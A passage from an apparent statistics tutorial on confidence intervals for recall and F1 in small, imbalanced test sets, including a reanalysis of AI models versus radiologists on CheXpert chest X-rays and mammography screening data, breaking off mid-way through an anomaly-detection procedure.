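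*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) measured the coverage of several methods in conditions typical of social science, where researchers often validate a text classifier on a few hundred hand-labelled texts. For F1, the simulated validation sets had 30 to 500 texts, with 10% positives on average.

### An interval for recall

Recall is the simpler case because it is a proportion. The textbook interval, the Wald interval, is the measured recall r plus or minus 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where n is the number of positives. For the force curves, where the model found 12 of 13 positives, this gives 0.78 to 1.07, although recall cannot exceed 1. If the model had found all 13, the interval would have had zero width.

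Both problems come from calculating the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) at the measured recall. The Wilson interval calculates it at each candidate for the true recall instead:

1. Take a candidate value p. If p were the true recall, the measured recall would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).
2. Keep p if the measured recall lies within z standard errors of it, that is, if (r − p)² ≤ z²·p(1 − p)/n. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.
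3. Solve this quadratic for the smallest and largest p that pass.

The two ends are

(n·r + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z·√(n·r(1 − r) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the recall the classifier would have if the test set had about four more positives, half of them found and half missed. This pulls the interval towards 0.5, strongly when there are few positives and hardly at all when there are many. For the force curves, the Wilson interval runs from 0.67 to 0.99. In Anglin's example, where recall is 0.88, the two intervals are almost the same with 300 positives: 0.843 to 0.917 for Wald and 0.838 to 0.912 for Wilson. With 30 positives, the Wald interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955.

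In Anglin's simulations of single proportions, Wald intervals contained a true recall of 0.95 only 40% of the time with ten positives. A classifier with that recall finds all ten positives 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and the interval then shrinks to the single point 1.00, which excludes 0.95. The coverage of Wilson intervals mostly stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%. Anglin prefers the similar Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the textbook formula.

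### The standard error of F1

F1 has no such ready-made interval, because its numerator and denominator both depend on chance. The delta method is a common way around this. It approximates a complicated score with a straight line near its measured value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, apply it to F1 using a gradient and a covariance matrix. The same derivation also works item by item.

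Write D for the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN. One more item in the test set changes F1 by roughly these amounts:

- a true positive raises it by 2(1 − F1)/D
- a false positive or a false negative lowers it by F1/D
- a true negative leaves it unchanged

By the definition of F1, 2TP equals F1·D, and FP + FN equals (1 − F1)·D. Summed over the whole test set, the increases and decreases therefore cancel exactly, so the average contribution of an item is zero. If the items are independent, the variance of F1 is then the sum of the squared contributions:

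TP·4(1 − F1)²/D² + (FP + FN)·F1²/D²

Substituting for TP and FP + FN once more leaves F1·(1 − F1)·(2 − F1)/D, and the standard error is its square root:

SE = √( F1·(1 − F1)·(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) )

This formula does not include true negatives. A test set with 9 true positives, 9 false positives and 1 false negative has the same F1 and the same standard error whether it also has 81 true negatives or 81,000. The size of a test set is therefore a poor guide to how certain its F1 is. The table gives the standard errors for the filter from the first section, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1.

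| Positive ratio | F1 | Items per 100 that are not true negatives | SE with 100 items | SE with 500 items | Items for a 95% interval of ±0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 55 | 0.03 | 0.01 | about 150 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 19 | 0.11 | 0.05 | about 1,700 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 11 | formula unusable | 0.06 | about 3,100 |

With 100 items and 10% positives, the 95% interval for F1 is 0.64 ± 0.21. Missing one more of the ten positives would lower F1 by 0.05. Going from 50% to 10% positives multiplies the number of items needed for a given margin of error by about eleven, partly because fewer of them count toward F1 and partly because an F1 of 0.64 is inherently noisier than one of 0.90. In the bottom row, ±0.05 is a third of the score, so F1 is uncertain even with 3,100 items.

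The difference between F1 scores from two independent test sets is more uncertain than either score alone. If each set has 100 items and 10% positives, the difference has a standard error of about 0.15, so the same filter could easily score 0.2 higher on one set than on the other. With 500 items each, the standard error is still 0.07. Two classifiers are easier to compare when they are scored on the same items, because they tend to misclassify the same ones and part of the noise cancels.

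The formula assumes that the number of positives varies from one test set to the next, as it does in a random sample. Fixing that number removes one source of variation. With exactly 50 positives among 500 items, for example, the filter's standard error is 0.036 rather than 0.047.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The delta method approximates the F1 curve with a straight line, which is accurate only if the counts stay close to their expected values. With one or two expected true positives, they do not. F1 can then take only a few widely spaced values, as in the ten-item test set of the previous section. The curve is also steepest near zero true positives, so losing one lowers F1 by more than gaining one raises it. A symmetric interval cannot reflect this asymmetry, and it can extend below 0 or above 1. If the classifier makes no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

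Bowyer and colleagues advise against such approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, but don't give an exact cutoff. For F1, the relevant count is the number of positives, not the total number of items. A test set of 500 with 1% positives has about five positives, so its entry of 0.06 in the table is only a rough guide.

A simple way to get a better interval for F1 is to calculate a Wilson interval for a related proportion, J, and convert both ends. J is TP / (TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among all items that either the reference or the classifier labels positive, and F1 equals 2J/(1 + J). For the filter on 100 items, J is 9/19, its Wilson interval is 0.27 to 0.68, and the F1 interval is 0.43 to 0.81. The delta method gives 0.44 to 0.85 for F1.

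The same calculation works for the two real validation sets. The telescope image set has 25 positives, so its reported recall of 0.92 and precision of 0.79 imply 23 true positives, 2 false negatives and 6 false positives.

| | Telescope images | Force curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positives | 25 | 13 |
| Recall, with Wilson interval | 0.92 (0.75 to 0.98) | 0.92 (0.67 to 0.99) |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
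| Interval from the delta method | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Interval converted from J | 0.72 to 0.93 | 0.14 to 0.36 |

The two classifiers have the same measured recall, and the F1 gap between them is far too large to be chance. The gap could still come largely from the share of positives, which is only 1.3% for the force curves. A confidence interval covers random variation in sampling items from one source and does not correct for a different share of positives.

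### Anglin's test of the bootstrap

Most researchers who want an interval for F1 use the bootstrap, a method that imitates the drawing of new test sets by resampling the one at hand. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, works like this for a test set of 100 texts:

1. Record for each text whether it is a true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative.
2. Draw 100 texts at random from the 100, putting each one back before the next draw. Some texts will come up several times and others not at all.
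3. Calculate F1 for the drawn texts.
4. Repeat the drawing many times (Anglin used 2,000) and sort the F1 scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Anglin's alternative first adds four invented texts (pseudo-counts), one for each cell of the confusion matrix. It then draws 104 texts from the resulting 104.

To compare the two methods, Anglin simulated 36 classifiers, one for each combination of true precision and true recall drawn from 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Together with a 10% share of positives, these values determine the probability of each cell in the confusion matrix. For each classifier and test set size, Anglin drew 1,000 test sets, calculated both intervals, and counted how often each interval contained the true F1.

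With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached even 90%. With 100 to 300 texts, coverage was often still below 95%. The version with pseudo-counts almost always reached 95% at every size.

One of the 36 cases shows why coverage falls short. If precision and recall are both 0.90 and 10% of texts are positive, then 9% of texts are true positives, 1% are false positives, 1% are false negatives and 89% are true negatives. The probability that a test set of 100 texts contains no errors is 0.98^100, or 13%. F1 is then 1.00, and so is the F1 of every resample that contains a positive, because a resample cannot contain an error that the test set lacks. The interval is the single point 1.00, which misses the true F1 of 0.90. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 87%, even if every other interval contains the true F1. With 30 texts, more than half of the test sets give a perfect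 score, and coverage is below 50%.

The pseudo-counts fix this by ensuring that some resamples include an error. They also pull the interval towards 0.5, the F1 the invented texts would score on their own, so adding more of them is not better. In Anglin's tests on single proportions, adding two invented successes and two invented failures overcorrected, and coverage for high scores on small samples sometimes fell sharply.

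Anglin tested F1 only at 10% positives. At 1%, a set of 100 texts has one real positive on average, and the pseudo-counts add two more. The interval then mostly reflects the pseudo-counts, so its good coverage in the study may not hold at 1%.

### Other tests of the same methods

Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar result with a Bayesian method. They also add one to each of the four counts, but then draw the four cell probabilities, which sum to one, from a Dirichlet distribution. They calculate F1 from each draw and use percentiles of those scores as the interval. On simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items, these intervals had close to the intended coverage, while bootstrap intervals had too little. The test somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated classifiers came from the distribution it assumes and half of the items were positive on average. When Bowyer and colleagues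 changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual approximations.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) got better results with the percentile bootstrap in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs from 19 real models on 12 medical image classification tasks, then drew thousands of artificial test sets from each distribution. They found the percentile bootstrap the most robust overall of the three bootstrap methods they compared, although a bias-corrected version had better coverage for F1 in small samples.

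This conflicts less with Anglin's result than it seems. André and colleagues did not test pseudo-counts, and they mostly report the typical case across many tasks, only some of which had imbalanced classes. With test sets of 50 images, the imbalanced tasks produced every case of unusually poor coverage for accuracy and 18 of the 23 cases for balanced accuracy.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses simulations and samples from real benchmark results to advise on small evaluations of AI systems. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics below 15 items.

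These rules concern averages over items, so they apply to accuracy and recall but not directly to F1. Recall is an average over the positives only, so a minimum of 15 positives requires about 150 texts if 10% are positive, and about 1,500 if 1% are. Fifteen is also very few. Even if a model finds all 15, the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 0.80 to 1. With six positives, as in one group of chest X-rays in the next section, the interval for a perfect recall starts at 0.61.

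### How many texts to label

Anglin also calculated how many positives a validation set needs for a recall interval of a given width. The second column below gives these numbers for a 90% interval around a recall of 0.90, using the bootstrap with pseudo-counts. Dividing them by the positive ratio gives the number of texts to label.

| Half-width | Positives needed | Texts at 25% positives | at 10% | at 1% |
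| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 25 | 100 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 396 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 0.025 | 389 | 1,556 | 3,890 | 38,900 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many positives. Worse classifiers also need more positives, because the noise in a proportion is largest near 0.5. At a recall of 0.80, a half-width of 0.05 takes 170 positives, while a 95% interval with the same half-width takes 138 at a recall of 0.90.

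The text counts give the required number of positives only on average. A random sample of 9,900 texts at 1% positives has 99 positives on average, but close to half of such samples have fewer. For a 95% chance of getting at least 99, the sample would need about 11,600 texts.

When positives are rare, few projects can label enough texts to find a hundred of them. This problem arises in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) with a tool that scans records of AI agents at work for rule violations. A hundred labelled violations would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of about 0.85 to within 8.5 percentage points, but if violations are rare, finding a hundred may be the main difficulty.

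One way to get more positives is to search for them separately, sample the negatives at random, and then correct F1 for the real share of positives with the formula from the first section. The positives still have to be representative. A keyword search, for example, will miss positives without those keywords, which may be the ones the classifier misses. The team also needs enough negatives to estimate the false positive rate accurately, because when only 1% of examples are positive, a small error in that rate has a large effect on F1.

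### When F1 is undefined

When 1% of items are positive, a random sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no positives (0.99 to the hundredth power), which leaves recall undefined (0/0). It takes 299 items to bring that risk below 5%. Even when 10% of items are positive, about 4% of samples of 30 texts, the smallest size in Anglin's study, contain no positives.

Precision is undefined whenever a classifier marks nothing as positive, which happens with cautious classifiers on small test sets. F1 in the form 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) usually still has a value when precision or recall is undefined. If the test set has no positives, F1 is zero when the classifier marks at least one item and undefined (0/0) when it correctly marks nothing.

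Software has to handle F1 scores of 0/0 somehow, and the choice affects averages over many small test sets. Suppose a classifier that makes no errors is scored on many samples of 100 items drawn from data with 1% positives. Its average F1 is about 0.63 if the software counts undefined scores as zero, and 1.00 if it leaves them out.

### F1 over cross-validation folds

Such averaging is routine in cross-validation, a way to test a classifier when data are scarce. The researcher splits the data into several parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been the test set once. This uses every positive for testing, but leaves very few in each fold.

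Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), found that researchers combined results across folds in three different ways and that most papers did not specify which. Their example is a real text classification task with 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive, split into four folds.

| Fold | Positives | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
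| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Averaging the four F1 scores gives 0.69. Calculating F1 from the mean precision and mean recall gives 0.73, and calculating it from the total counts over all folds (14 true positives, 19 false positives and 1 false negative) gives 0.58. All three calculations use the same predictions. The pooled score is lowest because the 13 false positives in fold 3 count in full, whereas in the averages the two good folds offset them.

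In a second task, the classifier labelled no examples as positive in one of the four folds. Pooling the counts across folds gave an F1 of 0.77. The two kinds of average gave 0.67 and 0.68 when that fold counted as zero, and 0.89 and 0.91 when it was left out.

To find out which method is right, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 items a million times, with classifiers whose true F1 they had set. Only pooling the counts across folds gave an almost unbiased result. When positives were rarest, averages were too low if they counted undefined folds as zero and too high if they skipped them. The differences were larger for less accurate classifiers and shrank as positives became more common. Forman and Scholz recommend always pooling the counts.

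They also recommend stratified folds, which spread the positives evenly. If 15 positives fall into ten folds at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one fold gets none. With 50 positives, the chance is about 5%.

Pooling removes the bias, but the pooled score is still noisy. The standard-error formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.17 for the pooled score of 0.58 in the first task. This figure is rough because each fold tests a separately trained classifier.

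### Items that come in groups

Every method so far treats the items as independent, but test items often come in groups, such as several texts by one author or several scans of one patient. A classifier that misclassifies one text by an author is likely to misclassify the next. In the extreme case, a test set of 500 texts might be 100 texts copied five times. At 10% positives, the formula would then give the filter a standard error of 0.05, when the real value is 0.11.

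Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1). B is the number of items per group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.1, 400 positives from 40 people are as informative as about 210 independent ones, and 400 positives from 8 people are as informative as about 68. Anglin puts the 95% interval around a recall of 0.90 at ±0.043 in the first case and ±0.093 in the second. Recruiting more people therefore narrows the interval more than collecting more texts from each person.

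Anglin simulated this with 5 to 50 people who wrote about 30 texts each, a true score of 0.90 and a ρ of about 0.11. Intervals calculated without accounting for the grouping contained the true score about 65% of the time. Adjusting for both the design effect and the small number of people raised this to about 95%. For F1, Anglin recommends a bootstrap that draws people at random and then texts from each person, with one invented person who contributes one text to each cell of the confusion matrix.

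Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, extend the delta method to grouped items. For F1, their method amounts to adding up the contributions within each group before squaring them:

SE² = Σ (2(1 − F1)·TP_g − F1·(FP_g + FN_g))² / D²

The sum runs over the groups, and TP_g, FP_g and FN_g are the counts in group g. If each item is its own group, this reduces to the earlier formula. In their simulations with 50 to 200 groups and strong correlation within them, intervals that ignored the groups often had coverage of only 20% to 40%. The corrected intervals had coverage of 91% to 96%.

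Testing on grouped items can require a larger test set even when the classifier works equally well on every group. Hong and colleagues also simulated a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.85 in every group, varying only the share of positives between groups. Its F1 was about 0.82. To have an 80% chance of showing that F1 is above 0.80, a study would need 71 groups of 100 items, or 7,100 items. If the items were independent, just under 3,000 would be enough.

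## Radiologists and AI models on the same chest X-rays

Splitting a test set into groups leaves fewer positives in each group and can change the share of positives. Both happened when Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with AI models on real chest X-rays and split the results by how many of the reference radiologists agreed. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 was 0.02 below the radiologists' on the whole test set, but 0.35 below on the X-rays where all the reference radiologists agreed. Much of the increase in the gap comes from a fall in the share of positives, and the 0.35 gap is based on six positive images.

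### The CheXpert test

The X-rays come from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays taken at Stanford Hospital. Five radiologists labelled each of the 500 cases in the test set, and their majority vote serves as the reference. Three other radiologists labelled the same cases, so their scores show how well an expert matches that vote.

Elangovan and colleagues gave the X-rays to four general-purpose models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. For each finding, they simply asked the models whether the patient had it. They sorted the images by agreement rate, which is 0.6 for a three-to-two vote, 0.8 for four to one, and 1.0 for a unanimous vote. The main analysis covers nine findings and leaves out others with very few positives.

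The split can differ between findings, as it does for lung opacity (an area of the lung that looks whiter than it should) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The radiologists' scores are averages over the three who were not on the reference panel.

| Finding | Agreement rate | Images | Positive ratio | Radiologists: accuracy / F1 | Gemini 3: accuracy / F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
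| Lung opacity | 0.6 | 106 | 0.519 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| | 0.8 | 125 | 0.536 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| | 1.0 | 269 | 0.528 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.6 | 142 | 0.507 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| | 0.8 | 196 | 0.372 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| | 1.0 | 162 | 0.037 | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.35 |

For lung opacity, the positive ratio stays near 0.53 in every group, and the radiologists' accuracy and F1 rise together. For cardiomegaly, their accuracy rises just as steeply, from 0.66 to 0.98, but F1 rises only from 0.64 to 0.70. The radiologists made far fewer errors on the unanimous images, but so few of those images are positive that even a couple of false positives lower F1 a lot. If half the images were positive and the error rates stayed the same, their F1 would be about 0.87.

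The gap between the radiologists and Gemini 3 shows the same effect. For cardiomegaly, the accuracy gap is 0.07 at both four-to-one and unanimous votes, but the F1 gap rises from 0.02 at four-to-one votes to 0.35 at unanimous votes.

### Why agreement and the positive ratio move together

The positive ratios and group sizes give the number of images in each group:

| Majority label | Three to two | Four to one | Unanimous |
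| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiomegaly | 72 | 73 | 6 |
| No cardiomegaly | 70 | 123 | 156 |
| Lung opacity | 55 | 67 | 142 |
| No lung opacity | 51 | 58 | 127 |

The panel was unanimous on 45% of the images without cardiomegaly but only 4% of those with it. On positives, 29% of individual votes went against the majority, compared with 15% on negatives. For lung opacity, the rates were 13% and 14%. The coin-toss model gives both classes the same agreement rate, which fits lung opacity well and cardiomegaly badly. Grouping cardiomegaly images by agreement therefore also changes the share of positives in each group, so a difference in F1 between groups reflects both agreement and the share of positives.

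One likely reason is that cardiomegaly is a matter of degree. The usual definition is a heart wider than half the chest, so many positives may lie just over the line while plenty of normal hearts are well below it. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* offers some support. In that study (2020), a radiologist reviewed randomly chosen X-rays from another dataset that AI models had misclassified for cardiomegaly, and judged all of them borderline. (They were all images the models got wrong, so they don't show how common borderline cases are among positives in general.)

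Radiologists may also differ in how readily they call a finding present, and one strict panel member is enough to prevent a unanimous yes. The three comparison radiologists had an average recall of 0.68 for cardiomegaly, with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.86 and 0.05 for lung opacity.

Elangovan and colleagues take the positive ratio into account. They report that the radiologists' F1 at full agreement averages 0.89 over the five findings with at least 10% positives, and 0.71 when the four rarer ones are included. They also plot the F1 that their formula predicts for each group. The formula would give 1.00 at full agreement, so they substitute an agreement rate of 0.985 in one figure and 0.97 in another. Lowering the rate from 0.985 to 0.97 reduces the predicted F1 from 0.99 to 0.97 for lung opacity and from 0.83 to 0.71 for cardiomegaly. The radiologists' actual F1 for cardiomegaly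 is 0.70, so only the prediction using 0.97 is close to it.

### Six positive images

Elangovan and colleagues give rounded scores rather than counts for the unanimous cardiomegaly group. Because the group has only six positives, the scores determine the counts almost completely. For example, Gemini 3 has a recall of 0.67, so it found four of the six. Its precision of 0.24 means it had 13 false positives, since 4/17 = 0.235, and these counts also reproduce its F1 and accuracy. The counts below were reconstructed in this way. The last column applies the same error rates to a set with 50% positives.

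| | Positives found, of 6 | False positives, of 156 | Accuracy | F1 | F1 at 50% positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists (average) | 4.7 | 1 to 3 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 | 4 | 13 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | about 78 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 differ by one false positive. Both score well below the radiologists, by 0.35 or more, but the gap would be 0.11 if half the X-rays were positive.

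The two models' recall is not clearly different from the radiologists'. The 95% Wilson interval for finding four out of six enlarged hearts runs from 0.30 to 0.90. The radiologists' recall averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is only possible if the three of them found three, five and six of the six, so one radiologist found fewer than either model. If Gemini 3 had found one more, its F1 would have been 0.42, and with one fewer it would have been 0.27.

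The evidence on false positives is stronger because there are 156 negatives. Gemini 3 wrongly marked 8% of them as positive, with an interval of 5% to 14%, while the radiologists averaged between 1% and 2%. The data therefore support the claim that Gemini 3 overcalls cardiomegaly on hearts that five radiologists considered normal, but not the claim that it misses more of the obvious cases.

Elangovan and colleagues also looked at images in which Gemini 3 missed cardiomegaly that all five panel members and at least two of the other three radiologists saw. These hearts were clearly enlarged, and a missed diagnosis could delay treatment for heart failure. A few such images are enough to show that the model makes serious errors, but not to estimate how often.

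The other two Gemini models make opposite errors. Gemini 2.5 found every positive but also labeled half the negatives as positive, while Gemini 3.1 labeled almost no images positive and found none of the true positives. Gemini 3.1 has the highest accuracy of the four models, but a rule that labels every image negative would be just as accurate. Gemini 2.5 would have the highest F1 of the four on a balanced set.

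### Support devices

The F1 gap for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, is much more reliable than the one for cardiomegaly. On the unanimous images, the radiologists have an F1 of 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 both have 0.76. This gap of 0.22 is smaller than the cardiomegaly gap, but it was measured on 345 images, about 158 of them positive. By the standard-error formula from the previous section, the 95% interval for Gemini 3's F1 is 0.71 to 0.80. The share of positives doesn't inflate the gap much either, because the gap would still be about 0.20 at exactly 50% positives.

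Even here, comparing F1 between agreement groups is misleading. Elangovan and colleagues describe the models' performance on support devices as largely the same at low and full agreement, and Gemini 3's F1 is indeed 0.75 and 0.76. But its error rates, reconstructed from the rounded scores, change a great deal:

| Agreement rate | Images | Positive ratio | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
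| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.580 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 105 | 0.705 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 345 | 0.458 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Gemini 3 gets better at recognising images without a device as agreement rises. Between the second and third rows, its recall stays the same and its false positive rate drops by almost 20 percentage points, but its F1 falls by 0.10, entirely because the positive ratio drops from 0.705 to 0.458.

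In the three-to-two group, the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 models all have a slightly higher F1 (0.73 to 0.75) than the radiologists (0.72). With 58% positives, marking every image as positive gives an F1 of 0.73, and Gemini 3 marked about 48 of the 50 images as positive. This is a simpler explanation than that of Elangovan and colleagues, who take such results as a sign that uncertain reference labels can hide a real difference in skill. The radiologists have higher accuracy (0.67 against 0.58 to 0.62), but on 50 images that is a difference of only a few answers.

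Cardiomegaly follows the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 has the highest F1 in the three-to-two group, 0.69. Marking every X-ray positive gives 0.67, and the radiologists average 0.64. The models therefore lead at low agreement partly because labelling nearly everything positive gives a relatively high F1 when about half the X-rays are positive.

### Mammograms

Elangovan and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much larger dataset. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in the German breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either found them suspicious, a consensus conference made the decision. Elangovan and colleagues used the 201,079 women whose radiologists did not report in the AI-supported viewer. The AI software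 had analysed these women's images too, and its "normal" tags were already visible in the worklist. Some radiologists used the AI-supported viewer to read the images tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which raised the share of cancers in the group without AI support.

| Two readers | Women | Positive ratio | AI: recall | AI: accuracy | AI: F1 | "Human": accuracy | "Human": F1 |
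| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreed | 15,834 | 0.229 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Agreed | 185,245 | 0.029 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 201,079 | 0.045 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

With this many women, chance has almost no effect on the results. When the readers agreed, the AI had a higher recall and a lower false positive rate, about 0.43 instead of 0.68, but its F1 fell from 0.39 to 0.11 because the share of positives was smaller. If that share had stayed at 22.9%, F1 would have risen to about 0.53.

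The table doesn't support a comparison with radiologists, for two reasons. The first is how the "human" score was calculated. The dataset has no extra radiologist to compare with the reference, so Elangovan and colleagues used a randomly chosen reference label instead. If both readers agree, that label always matches the reference, so every score is 1.00. If they disagree and a third label decides, two of the three labels match, so accuracy has to be close to two thirds. Putting two thirds and the ratio of 0.229 into the coin-toss formula gives an F1 of 0.48, as in the table. Any group of radiologists with the same votes would get these scores, however skilled they were.

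The other reason is that the comparison is probably based on a misreading of the AI's labels. The software in the German study tags some mammograms as normal, triggers an alert for a few highly suspicious ones, and makes no confident prediction on the rest. Among these 201,079 women, it tagged 107,164 as normal and found 3,140 highly suspicious. The AI's accuracy and recall in the table imply about 95,000 positives, which is close to the 93,915 women whose mammograms it did not tag as normal. Elangovan and colleagues thus appear to have counted every mammogram without a "normal" tag as "suspicious", including some 90,000 on which the software made no confident prediction.

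The reference label also records whether radiologists were suspicious, and most suspicious mammograms turn out not to show cancer. Eisemann and colleagues report 1,202 confirmed cancers in this group, of which the software had tagged 25 as normal. Measured against confirmed cancer, "not normal" has a recall of 0.98, a precision of 0.013 and an F1 of 0.025. That F1 looks terrible, but the tag is meant to pick out mammograms that need less attention, and for this purpose the 25 missed cancers matter much more than the F1. (The recall is probably too high, because cancers that the radiologists also missed are not in the count.)

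### The 80% threshold

Elangovan and colleagues advise splitting results by agreement when an overall score is below 80%. In support, they say that a random labeller has a 2% chance of reaching 80% accuracy on 30 items. Their own binomial formula gives a 0.07% chance of reaching 80% and a 2% chance of reaching 70%.

A fixed threshold works poorly for F1 because the F1 of an uninformed guess depends on the share of positives. Labelling everything positive gives an F1 of 0.80 when two thirds of the items are positive, and 0.83 in the four-to-one group for support devices, where 70.5% are positive. Gemini 2.5 scores 0.84 in that group, so it passes the threshold but barely beats the baseline. On images where the panel was unanimous about cardiomegaly, the radiologists miss the threshold with an F1 of 0.70, although 98% of their answers match the panel's.

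Accuracy has the opposite problem. On the same cardiomegaly images, Gemini 3.1 reaches 96% without finding a single enlarged heart.

Scores below 80% can also support firm conclusions. Over all 500 images, Gemini 3 has an F1 of 0.78 for support devices and the radiologists have 0.93. Gemini 3's score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Whether a comparison is sound depends on the number of positives and negatives, the baseline at that ratio and the quality of the reference labels. These are worth checking whether a score is low or high.

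### Reporting results by agreement group

The advice to split results by agreement has better support than the threshold. An overall score combines images that divide experts and images they agree on, and errors are harder to excuse when the experts agree. The split works as intended for lung opacity. Gemini 3's F1 is 0.05 below the radiologists' overall and 0.07 below on the unanimous images, which have nearly the same positive ratio and include 142 positives.

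The split needs enough positives in each group, though. *VisualCheXbert* (2021), an earlier study on the same test set, scored only conditions with at least 50 positives among the 500 cases. Cardiomegaly meets that minimum, with 151. If the same minimum applied to the unanimous groups, only three of the nine findings would qualify: support devices with 158 positives, lung opacity with 142, and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the tissue around it) with 95. Pneumonia has two positives in its unanimous group and consolidation has one.

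The "agreed" group in the mammography data probably contains more doubtful cases than the unanimous CheXpert groups, because only two readers had to agree. If each expert has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular label, two experts agree 68% of the time, but five are unanimous only 33% of the time.

Elangovan and colleagues ask for each group's scores to be reported with its size, positive ratio and number of reference labels per item. Readers can use this information with recall and precision to calculate both error rates and recompute F1 at a common ratio, as in the cardiomegaly table above. Publishing the four counts for each group would be simpler and would also let readers merge groups that are too small.

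Merging the four-to-one and unanimous groups for cardiomegaly gives 358 images, 79 of them positive. On these, Gemini 3's reconstructed counts are 64 true positives, 15 false negatives and 55 false positives, for an F1 of 0.65. The radiologists' average rates give an F1 of about 0.72. The gap of 0.07 is a fifth of the gap on the unanimous images alone. Gemini 3 finds 81% of the enlarged hearts and wrongly marks 20% of the normal ones, while the radiologists find about 72% and wrongly mark about 8%.

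## Anomaly detectors: raising F1 by changing the test split

In anomaly detection, researchers set the share of positives in the test set when they split a dataset into training and test data, often without meaning to. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, tested one type of detector on three datasets. On one dataset, they raised its F1 from 0.10 to 0.97 by changing only the split and the threshold, although the detector got no better at telling anomalies from normal items.

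### One-class training and two ways to test

An anomaly detector looks for items that differ from most of the data, such as fraudulent payments or readings from a failing machine. Anomalies are rare and varied, so many detectors train only on normal items, which is called one-class training. The detector then gives each new item an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual items.

Turning anomaly scores into labels requires a threshold, but there is no obvious way to choose one for a detector trained without anomalies. The usual solution is to assume a contamination rate (the field's name for the positive ratio) and flag that share of the items, starting from the highest score.

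Fourure and colleagues compare two procedures. The first is the textbook one:

1. Split the dataset at random, for example into 80% training data and 20% test data.
2. Take the anomalies out of the training data and train on the normal items that remain.
3. Score all the original training data, anomalies included, and set the threshold so that the number of flagged items equals the number of anomalies.
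4. Apply this threshold to the test data and calculate F1.

The training anomalies only help to set the threshold here, which is wasteful when there are few of them. The second procedure recycles them:

1. Split the dataset as before.
2. Move every anomaly from the training data into the test data.
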